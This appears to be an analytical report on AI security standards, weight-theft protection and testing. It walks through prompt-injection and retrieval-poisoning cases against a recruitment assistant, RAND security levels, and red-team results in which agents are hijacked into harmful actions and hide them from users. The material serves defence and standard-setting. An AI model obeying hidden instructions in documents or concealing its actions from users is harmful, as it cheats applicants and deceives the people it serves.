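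Under the draft, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) first describes the circumstances in which the system will run, then identifies its vulnerabilities and the threats that could exploit them. The provider assesses each risk by combining the probability of an incident with the size of the loss, then selects measures, tests them and documents the whole process. The sections on vulnerabilities and threats each link these to the measures, so an auditor should be able to trace a measure back to the weakness it addresses.

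The measures form a grid. Its rows are five types of attack or weakness, taken from the Act:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which in the Act means tampering with pre-trained components
- evasion by manipulated inputs
- confidentiality attacks, which include extracting a system's hidden instructions
- model flaws, which the Act mentions without defining

For each row, the draft has separate sections on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. "Control" means limiting the consequences over time. The 25 sections fill about 12 pages, roughly half a page each, and have to apply to every kind of high-risk system. A further section, about a page long, covers threats to generative AI. The table of contents doesn't show it divided into these five parts.

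CEN and CENELEC state in the introduction to their draft that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the draft does not guarantee protection against every attack. They also allow a provider to use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as the provider can justify them in its technical documentation.

The first statement is honest, because no general proofs of security exist for these models. The permission to use alternatives is harder to judge. A small company may have good reasons to choose a different defence, and requiring the same one for everyone could make products less safe. But a provider could justify a cheap measure by calling a better one unattainable. The exception would be much safer if the alternative had to pass the same tests as the measure it replaced.

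### A recruitment assistant meets two hostile documents

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads job applications, consults a store of reference documents, drafts a shortlist and emails candidates. The EU AI Act generally treats such recruitment tools as high-risk. One applicant writes in white text on a white CV that the assistant should rank them first. Separately, someone slips a false guide to professional qualifications into the reference store. The guide describes a worthless certificate as equivalent to an engineering degree, but contains no instructions to the assistant.

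The relevant circumstances are that strangers write the CVs and the assistant can send email. The system has two vulnerabilities. The model cannot reliably tell its instructions from the documents because it receives both as a single stream of text, and the store accepts new documents without checking them. The threats are a dishonest applicant and, perhaps, a seller of certificates. Hidden text is easy to add, so that attack is fairly likely, and it would deny an honest applicant a fair chance at the job. An instruction to email other people's applications to an outsider would probably be rarer but more serious.

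The provider can now choose measures. These are illustrations of each response, not quotations from the draft:

| Response | Hidden instruction in a CV | False guide in the store |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Pass on only text that a human reader could see | Accept documents only from approved sources |
| Detect | Flag CVs that contain text addressed to an AI | Flag new documents that contradict existing ones |
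| Respond | Set the CV aside for a person to assess | Remove the guide and suspend the affected shortlists |
| Resolve | Repair the filter and retest it with this CV | Restore a clean copy of the store and redo the shortlists |
| Control | Require a person's approval for every email | Limit how far one document can change a ranking |

It is less obvious which row of the grid each attack belongs in. The Act defines training data as data used to fit the model's learnable parameters, and the false guide changes none of them. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty with models that read a table of examples each time they make a prediction. These examples fall somewhere between the Act's definitions of training data and input data. CEN and CENELEC include data used "during inference or retrieval processes" in their definition of data poisoning,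 so the guide belongs in that row. ETSI's definition mentions only training datasets.

An attacker has to poison training data before training, when developers typically have a chance to check it. But anyone who can write to a live document store can alter it at any time and so influence the model's answers. A provider therefore can't rely on a single check before launch.

The hidden instruction could fit several categories of attack. The draft defines it as indirect prompt injection, which probably belongs under generative AI. It also resembles evasion, because it makes the assistant misjudge a particular CV, and it would be a confidentiality attack if it were used to extract the assistant's own confidential instructions. This overlap is harmless if the provider takes all the relevant measures. But if the tests for one category are easier to pass, the provider has a reason to classify the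 attack under that category.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 15(5) into questions for the provider of such an assistant. They include which measures prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks, whether the provider keeps logs securely enough to investigate an incident, and what contractual safeguards it has when it builds on someone else's general-purpose model. The question about contracts is especially useful because the provider usually cannot inspect that model's training data and has to rely on the contract for protection against poisoning. But a provider can answer all of these questions with a well-written description, even if the measures don't work.

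Testing should make up for this. The draft has sections on red-teaming, in which people play the attacker, and on tests for poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and exploitation of the model. It also covers the events that trigger a new test and what the tester should assume the attacker knows.

For the recruitment assistant, a tester might hide instructions in 200 CVs and find that four of them change the ranking, an attack success rate of 2%. Even at this low rate, if 100 dishonest applicants each had an independent chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is 87%.

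The section on acceptance criteria should settle whether 2% is good enough, since CEN and CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. But the whole section shares a single page with the sections on exploitation tests and red-teaming and the start of the documentation rules. That is too short to set limits for CV sorters, medical devices and every other high-risk system. The section probably explains how providers should set their own limits. The provider of the recruitment assistant would then decide whether its 2% was a pass.

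### How the two texts compare

ETSI's standard has a wider scope than the CEN-CENELEC draft. It includes staff training, access controls, incident plans and the deletion of old models, and it applies whether or not the law counts a system as high-risk. CEN and CENELEC write mainly for providers of high-risk systems and leave conventional cybersecurity to other standards. If a thief broke into a server and copied the recruitment assistant's weights, ETSI's requirement to put "proportionate protections" around confidential weights would clearly be relevant, but defending the server itself would fall outside the CEN-CENELEC draft.

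The draft is more specific than ETSI about attacks. A provider that follows it has to consider how to prevent, detect and recover from data poisoning. ETSI lists indirect prompt injection among the risks in its introduction, but none of its 72 provisions mentions it by name. The general duty to withstand attacks covers it but doesn't specify what a developer should do. ETSI is often more concrete about everyday practice, though, as with the published hashes or the suggestion to limit how fast customers can query a model.

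ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) illustrates the provisions with cases such as a hospital chatbot, a fraud detector and a law firm's research tool. Developers may choose solutions other than those it describes. In the guide, "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk. A separate ETSI conformance specification, not the guide, covers how to verify that a company has met each provision.

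Neither text guarantees a buyer a particular level of resistance to attack. The draft probably comes closer, because it links each attack to a kind of test and requires some criterion for passing. ETSI's provisions are easier to audit where they require a document, a permission or a plan, but an auditor who finds all of these still doesn't know how often an attack would succeed.

### Are such requirements too vague to enforce?

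Critics have made this complaint about earlier AI frameworks. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reviewed NIST's risk-management framework, a data-protection toolkit from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI, line by line. It counted 136 security concerns that could arise if a company followed the recommendations exactly as written: 78 in the NIST framework, 30 in the toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. Its examples of vague wording include a call to ensure "system resilience" that sets no benchmark and one to audit systems "periodically" that gives no interval.

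The study's scores are much weaker than its examples. The researchers rated the likelihood of each concern from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, multiplied the two, and used the results to calculate several measures. The percentage of risks that the study calls "unaddressed" is the share of identified concerns that the researchers rated high or extremely high, regardless of whether anyone has addressed them. That share is 69% for the NIST framework, 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the ICO toolkit.

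The percentages also don't match the study's counts. It rates 49 of the 78 NIST concerns as high or extremely high, 17 of the 28 in ALTAI and 19 of the 30 in the ICO toolkit. That is 63%, 61% and 63%, so the frameworks are nearly the same on this measure. The study also defines the risk levels in two ways, with a matrix and with numerical cut-offs, which may explain the mismatch. Its discussion section gives another figure for NIST, 56%.

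Another measure, the "root cause vulnerability score", is the share of total risk that comes from each category of cause. The shares add up to 1, so their average depends only on the number of categories. NIST and the ICO toolkit each have four categories and an average of 0.25, while ALTAI has three and an average of 0.33. ALTAI's average is higher only because it had no concerns in the fourth category, but the study treats it as a sign of greater vulnerability.

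The "attack vector" score has a similar problem. ALTAI gets the worst score, 0.51, mainly because 19 of its 28 concerns fall into one category. Squaring each category's share of the concerns and adding the squares reproduces the published score for all three frameworks. The score therefore measures how concentrated the concerns are, which has little to do with how easily an attacker could succeed.

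The underlying judgements deserve somewhat more trust. The researchers agreed closely about which passages raised concerns, but the four outside experts reviewed only some of the findings. The researchers also assumed that a company follows one framework and has no other protection. Few companies work that way, and, as the researchers acknowledge, none of the three documents was written mainly as a security standard. Some of the study's real-world examples are not security failures, such as the British algorithm that produced unfair exam grades in 2020.

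Even so, the complaint about wording also applies to newer texts. A company cannot know in advance whether it has done enough to "withstand" attacks, and a regulator would struggle to prove that it has not. Because EN 304 223 is a security standard, ETSI cannot defend its wording by saying that security was not the document's main purpose.

Standard-setters have a better reply: precise technical rules become outdated quickly. A rule that required assistants to filter out white text would not stop instructions hidden in an image, and attackers would switch methods as soon as they learned of it. Standards bodies cannot keep up. Work on prEN 18282 began in October 2024, according to DIN, so it will have taken more than two years if it appears on schedule. ETSI was quicker, but still needed eight months to turn its own published specification into a European standard.

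ETSI's earlier security standard for internet-connected consumer devices focuses on outcomes and lets manufacturers choose their own solutions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*. A separate specification describes how to assess the devices, and Germany's cybersecurity agency says this specification makes test results comparable. For generative AI, ETSI (2026) has announced a report with "more prescriptive" specifications where necessary. The announced topics include deepfakes, misinformation and copyright, but not prompt injection.

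The argument that specific requirements become outdated is convincing for defensive techniques, but it does not justify every vague provision. Recording the address of each web page used for training and reading the logs will remain useful whatever attackers do next, and ETSI could have required both. A standard could also require that text in an outside document can never make an assistant send an email without a person's approval. That rule does not prescribe a technique, and a tester can check whether a system meets it.

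Pass marks and lists of attacks go out of date, so they belong in a separate test document that a committee can revise more often than the standard. The committee could then add an attack, such as instructions hidden in images, to the recruitment assistant's test without revising the standard itself.

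## What would it take to protect model weights from theft?

ETSI requires "proportionate protections" for confidential weights, but what is proportionate depends on who wants the weights and what they could do with a copy.

A company that sells access to a model over the internet can refuse a request, suspend an account or fix a weakness for every user at once. None of these measures affects a stolen copy of the weights, which works without the developer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that a thief could remove the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale. The copy would still run even if a regulator fined the developer or ordered it to withdraw the model.

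Theft also saves the thief most of the cost of a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, and an estimate that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief still needs computers and the model's architecture, but may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

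Weights are easier to guard than most of a developer's secrets. The files of a leading model fill terabytes, so copying them takes time and may show up in network traffic. Most staff can also use the model without access to the files. Protection is probably hardest once customers are using the model. Developers tend to train models on purpose-built clusters, but *CloakLM* (2026) notes that they serve customers from rented chips and shared data centres in many places.

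The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND counts at least one leading model that leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak reassurance, because national security experts told RAND that most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

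### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, which range from exploiting outdated software to bribing an employee, planting a job candidate and breaking in with weapons. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The experts then rated how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker, and RAND defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

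| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
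| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Copy-resistant interfaces, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on output, encryption during computation, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of security |

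Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The step from SL2 to SL3 is especially important because SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

RAND defines each security level (SL) by its result. An SL3 system, for example, "can likely thwart" crime syndicates. RAND then lists measures that experts think would achieve that result, but a developer could complete the SL3 list and still lose its weights to a syndicate. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

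The word "likely" also does not account for repeated attempts. According to RAND, the most capable countries can each mount more than 100 operations of the SL4 type a year. If a developer's defences stopped 95% of such operations, ten attempts on its weights would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

The lists may also be out of date. RAND describes attackers by their numbers, time and money, but a hacker with $10,000 and current AI tools can probably do more than one with the same budget could in 2024. A developer that adopted the SL2 measures two years ago may no longer have SL2 security.

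### A standard for the highest level

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. In March 2026 Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a preliminary *SL5 Standard for AI Security* to prepare for SL5. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that brings together security staff from AI companies, chip and data-centre specialists, and former officials. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but this does not imply that they endorse the standard.

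The SL5 standard builds on NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use. NIST leaves blanks in many of the controls for each organisation to fill in. For example, one control requires entrance vestibules with interlocking doors at "organization-defined locations", and SL5 specifies every entrance to and exit from the protected zones. An organisation that already follows NIST can therefore see what SL5 would add.

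The first version has 43 controls in ten families. Ten of the controls mainly refer the reader to NIST's guidance on supply chains. Many ordinary security measures are missing because Thiergart and colleagues began with the buildings, hardware and vetted staff that take years to prepare. A company can change its password rules in a week, but it cannot quickly add radio shielding to a finished data centre or security features to a finished chip.

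The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. This seems sensible while nobody knows when a model will need such protection. But to keep the option open, a company must pay for shielded buildings and special chips long before it knows whether it will use them.

Under the standard, the company develops its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections and keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated parts of that network. Customers therefore cannot use a model that runs there, so the design suits models kept for internal research, perhaps to automate AI development. To sell access to a model, the company would have to move it to a less protected system.

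### Three controls in detail

Control SC-7(10) limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. Hardware enforces the limit, so it holds even if an intruder controls the software and nobody notices. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the company wants stealing them to take at least a year, by which time the model would be at least a year old. The limit would have to be about 63 kilobytes a second, which is enough for roughly 16,000 tokens of text each second.

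That limit would be too tight for a company that runs 10,000 AI agents at 50 tokens a second each. Their output would need about two megabytes of bandwidth a second, and a thief using the same connection could take the weights in under 12 days. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the time to about three days, probably with some loss of quality. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out less data, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from answers. They acknowledge that the control works only if the weights are much larger than the necessary output, and they let each company set its own limit.

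The same limit makes it hard to train one model at several sites, because the sites must exchange huge amounts of data. The standard allows larger transfers only on encrypted physical media. Couriers carrying drives between data centres once a day might work for some kinds of training, but Thiergart and colleagues call this speculative.

Control PE-2(3) allows only people with the highest of five company clearances to enter the protected zones without an escort, and it requires two authorised people to be present at all times. This would make it much harder for a lone employee to plug in a device or remove a drive, but two employees working together could still do so.

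This control may be stricter than intended. The highest clearance is for people who look after the weights, yet every terminal on the isolated network must be inside a protected zone. Taken literally, this means a researcher who never touches the weights would need either that clearance or an escort all day. Clearing hundreds of researchers would undermine the aim of keeping the trusted group small. Private vetting is also limited because a company cannot search intelligence files for a job applicant's foreign contacts. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question and say that government help may be necessary.

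Control SA-4 lists the security features that companies should require in their contracts for AI chips. The chips must keep the host computer out of their protected memory, encrypt data that passes between chips, run only approved code and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because they rely on the host's processor to isolate memory. Buyers have to request these features before the manufacturer finalises the design, so the control is useful mainly to companies large enough to influence a chip maker's plans.

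SA-4 also requires shielded racks for computers that handle the weights, because a spy can recover information from the radio waves that electronics give off. The shielding must reduce these signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. An inspector can measure this, unlike the duty to "withstand" attacks in ETSI's standard. For now, though, the inspector could be the company's own chief security officer, whom SA-4 allows to approve the facility.

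### Why know-how is harder to guard

A developer can protect its weights and still lose the knowledge it used to make them. In July 2026, RAND extended its scale to this problem in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months because of such improvements.

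The report lists 44 ways to steal insights, including six that RAND added to cover this kind of theft. Spies can look over a researcher's shoulder on a train, question a former employee or draw out a secret at a conference. Limiting how much data can leave a Weight Enclave would not help, because some of the most valuable ideas fit into a few sentences. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even the idea behind the transformer, the design used in most language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

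A stolen insight is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to train a model with it. But a good training method can improve every later model, whereas stolen weights give the thief only one model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of insight security against the same five classes of attacker. Their main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments with code names and separate confidentiality agreements. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, and staff must follow strict travel rules and submit publications for review. At level 5, staff may work in only one of the most sensitive compartments, and the company might have to provide living quarters on site.

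The top security levels could seriously damage the research they protect, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects, and compartments prevent this. Such restrictions are probably not worthwhile for an insight that rivals will discover within months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that judgement to each organisation, which is reasonable, although a company has little reason to consider the harm that a leak could do to other people.

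### What developers promise

Developers' safety frameworks describe how they will protect dangerous models, but rarely name a RAND level that the company already meets. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its existing "ASL-3" protections, but Anthropic does not translate these into a RAND level.

For more dangerous models, Anthropic separates its own plans from its advice to the industry. It says that models able to automate AI research, or to replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". For its own models, it promises ambitious security research projects and at least ASL-3 protections against the weapons threat, but says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide advice unilaterally.

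This is a weaker promise than before. Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it could not implement the required protections, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since a careful developer might otherwise fall behind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic should try very hard to do at least what it thinks everyone should have to do.

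Anthropic's argument has some merit because a thief can choose the least protected company. If five developers have similar models and one reaches SL4, a foreign agency can steal from another. But unlike a pause in development, good security also protects the company's own lead. The argument is therefore a better reason for Anthropic to ask for common rules than to settle for less than SL4 if it can afford SL4.

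There is less evidence about other developers, and it is older. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's study of weights, criticised version 2 of Google DeepMind's framework for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo also found no concrete security commitments in OpenAI's equivalent framework. Both frameworks date from early 2025, so they may not reflect what the companies do now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to stopping crime syndicates and insiders, which is RAND's definition of SL3, while others had made no public commitment.

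Vague wording makes some security promises hard to judge. One developer wrote that its controls would make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state actors and eventually for states. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored it 0% for measurable security thresholds. The score reflects the wording of the promise, not how well the company guards its weights.

Outsiders agree that nobody has reached SL5. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of that level, and that AI may well automate AI research before any company reaches it. Estimates for the lower levels are much less certain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" measures like those at the lower levels. Without inspections, buyers and governments have to rely mainly on what the companies say.

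### What protection costs

The higher security levels slow research. Some of RAND's experts said that a company cannot secure its weights unless it limits access to a few dozen people at most, while others called such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. The SL5 standard also bans interactive programming inside Weight Enclaves, so a researcher studying a model's inner workings could not change a line of code and rerun it until the company had tested and signed the new version.

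Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposes that the US government own them and run them with private partners. He suggests starting with small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them. These would test the technology before anyone paid for a full-scale centre, and could house a model that turned out after training to need emergency protection.

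Secrecy also hinders safety research. Outside researchers find problems that a company's own staff miss, and some of their methods require direct access to the weights. They could still work in a protected facility, but few academics would accept constant escorts and a review of everything they publish. A standard could make this research easier by requiring companies to offer outsiders a secure interface for common experiments.

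Nevo argues that companies will spend too little on security because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and fear losing ground to competitors. This is a good reason for common minimum rules, but it doesn't show that every leading model needs SL5. The extra protection is worthwhile only if a thief could use the model to do serious harm that they couldn't do with a freely available one.

### Copying a model through its answers

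A competitor can copy many of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The copy is not exact and may do poorly on tasks the questions did not cover, but distillation can save much of the work of developing those abilities independently.

RAND lists distillation among 38 attacks, and at SL3 it recommends limiting how much each account can use the model and blocking suspicious queries. These measures help, but a competitor can open more accounts. With a limit of a million tokens a day per account, a thousand accounts can collect a billion a day, and each will look like an ordinary busy customer. Stricter limits would also affect genuine customers. Locked rooms and shielded racks don't prevent distillation, because the competitor uses the answers that the company sells.

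US developers such as OpenAI have accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling their models. AI companies commonly distil their own models to make smaller ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, so the dispute is mainly about permission. A security standard can require a company to look for groups of accounts working together to distil a model, but it cannot settle whether a competitor may learn from answers it has paid for.

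### Models that anyone can download

Protecting a model's weights from theft serves no purpose once the developer has published them. RAND therefore leaves open-weight models out of its scale and says developers should consider a model's risks before deciding to publish it. A standard for these models would have to focus on that decision and on the integrity of the files.

Deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs particular care because the developer can't recall the copies. Users can retrain the model to remove its refusals, so testing only the version the developer plans to publish would miss much of the risk. Testers should also try to remove the safeguards and then measure what the model can do. Until the developer has the results, it should guard the weights as closely as those of any other model with the same abilities, because a thief could otherwise publish them before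 the developer has decided.

Once a model is published, users need to know that they have the genuine files. An attacker could add a backdoor to a popular model and upload the altered version to another website. The cryptographic hashes that ETSI requires would reveal the change if users get them from the developer rather than from the site hosting the altered files.

A closed model needs less protection once anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model. Stealing the closed one then adds little to the public risk, although its owner may still want to protect its business. A standard that required SL4 for every model above a fixed level of ability would eventually impose heavy costs for little public benefit. It would be better to base the requirement on what a model can do beyond the best open ones, and to review it whenever a much stronger open model appears.

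## How can a model be tested against attackers who adapt?

Securing a model's weights does not stop a customer from persuading the model to help with a crime, or malicious instructions in a document from making it act against its user. These attacks come through the ordinary interface, and attackers try something else when an attempt fails. ETSI's standard sets no limit on how often such attacks may succeed, and the CEN-CENELEC draft probably does not either, so the protection each provides depends heavily on the tests.

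### The parts of a test

A test against attackers who adapt needs a threat model, a set of tasks, a budget for the attacker, a scoring rule, a success rate calculated from the scores and, if someone has to act on the result, a pass mark. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that had all of these except a pass mark. The security company Gray Swan ran it in late 2025 with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Over three weeks, 464 people tried to hijack 13 leading models working as agents that could use tools, edit code or operate a computer.

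In the threat model, each attacker controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a web page. Attackers could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which harmful action they had to trigger, which is more than most real attackers know. But they had only one turn, so they could not build on a partial success as a real attacker might.

Each of the 41 tasks paired an innocent request with a harmful action in the same area of work. In one, a user asks the agent to look for urgent emails, and the attacker wants it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. The attackers were limited by their own time, but they had live feedback and a chance at $40,000 in prizes. In most tasks, an attack succeeded only if a program found that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model found that the agent's reply hid this from the user.

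The *attack success rate* is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, but testers can count attempts in different ways. Participants made 271,588 attempts and sent 67,634 of them to the judges. They succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of all attempts or 12.8% of those sent to the judges. Dziemian and colleagues use the first figure. A standard that specified only a "success rate" would let the developer choose which attempts to count.

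The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 would have passed a test with a 1% pass mark, yet participants hijacked it at least once in 13 of the 37 tasks that counted towards the results. A low average doesn't rule out a reliable attack on an easy task, because thousands of failed attempts on hard tasks can outweigh it.

An average success rate also doesn't reflect how much harm each successful attack would do. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and first published in January 2025, reports an average success rate of 57% over five tasks. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to download and run a malicious program. A 10% success rate on the second would be worse than 90% on the first, so a standard should require a separate result for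 each task.

The choice of threat model can change which product looks safer. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, attacked the same models with single messages and with longer conversations. The two success rates differed by 55 percentage points for one model, and longer conversations worked better against some models but worse against others. A vendor that sells a chatbot for long conversations could make it look safe by testing only single-message attacks.

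### Why a fixed list of attacks flatters a model

The easiest way to test a model is to replay a list of known attacks, but developers who have seen the list can train the model to resist every attack on it without fixing the underlying weakness.

CAISI's staff measured how large the resulting error can be, using an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack in AgentDojo, a public test suite, hijacked the agent 11% of the time. Working with red-teamers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the staff then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the tasks and testing them on others they had set aside. The success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces they had not been designed for. The model was the same throughout, so the 11% mostly reflected how little effort had gone into attacking it.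 *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found the same pattern more widely, with defences that had looked strong in fixed tests failing against attackers who adapted.

It also matters which models the attacks on a list were collected from. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Collecting attacks by breaking weak models is easy, but a committee that did so would end up with a list that makes every strong model look invulnerable.

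Skilled attackers do better than a list of known jailbreak techniques mainly by knowing which ones to combine. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), written for the non-profit FAR.AI, sorted publicly known techniques into 67 building blocks. A computer assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand. A combination counted as a "universal" jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (6%) and 385 of the expert's (77%) met that threshold. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random combinations (2%) and 231 of the expert's (46%) did. Both approaches succeeded against the same models in the same fields, so the expert did not find new kinds of weakness.

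Neither approach found a universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but all 1,500 combinations were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack based on the model's responses because running them at that scale would have cost too much, though they note that these methods can work best on the strongest models. AISI's red team does adapt its attacks. In spring 2026, the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A standard that used only fixed combinations would probably have passed that chatbot, since Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in any OpenAI model they tested that summer.

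### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and assume for now that the attempts are independent. The chance of 300 failures in a row is

**(1 − p)³⁰⁰**

If p were 2%, this would be about 0.2%, so a clean result would be a remarkable fluke. If p were 0.5%, it would be about 22%, which is not remarkable at all. At 95% confidence, testers rule out only those values of p that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The boundary lies where (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so

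**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099**

or just under 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean attempts gives almost the same answer and works for any large test.

The attacker's side of the calculation is similar. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that 1,000 independent attempts all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

**1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%**

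Such an attacker succeeds once on average, but the figure is not 100% because some attackers succeed two or three times and others never do.

Together the two formulas show how little a small test can promise:

| Test attempts, all of them failures | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 real attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
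| 30,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 4.9% |

To be fairly sure that 1,000 attempts would all fail, testers need to see about 60,000 failures in a row. In Gray Swan's competition, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5.

Even many failed attacks are evidence only about attackers like the ones who tried. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attacks. By the formula, the true rate of successful attacks should be below 0.05%. Willison still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed. The formula cannot answer this objection because it treats the 6,000 attempts as a random sample of all future attacks, and no test can draw such a sample when some of those attacks do not exist yet.

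### Why real attempts are not independent

When CAISI tried each of its five attacks 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, each attack would almost certainly have worked at least once. The rate probably stayed lower because the tasks differed. Some attacks work almost every time and others almost never, and repeating an attack that the model reliably resists achieves very little.

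In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reposted a comparison of how often attackers hijacked two models. They hijacked GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 0.2% and 2.0%. Both 15-attempt rates were lower than the roughly 38% and 3% expected if the attempts had been independent.

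So the formula exaggerates the danger from attackers who merely repeat themselves, but it can badly understate the danger from those who learn. A red-teamer's hundredth attempt draws on 99 failures and may be much better than the first. In Gray Swan's competition, attacks on several models succeeded more often after a few thousand attempts, perhaps because participants had found an approach worth reusing. One participant's template, with small changes of wording, worked in 21 of the 41 tasks and on nine models. Once a template like that circulates, a thousand attackers' attempts are no longer independent and will mostly succeed or fail together.

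Defenders also react, by suspending accounts or blocking a new attack within hours. A test that gives the attacker unlimited attempts ignores this protection.

A standard should therefore require testers to report what they observed, without extrapolating from a single rate. They should state how much effort the first success took, and how many tasks they had broken after 1, 15 and 100 attempts. Effort includes the number of testers, their skill, their tools and their computing power. UK AISI has found that agents can solve harder tasks when evaluators allow them more computing power, and the same presumably applies to agents that search for attacks.

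Working time is also an imperfect measure because testers improve. Testers who have spent a year building tools will break the same model faster than they did at the start, so a fall from six hours to three might mean better testers or a worse model. Having the same team also attack an older model each time would help tell the two apart.

### What public tests have found

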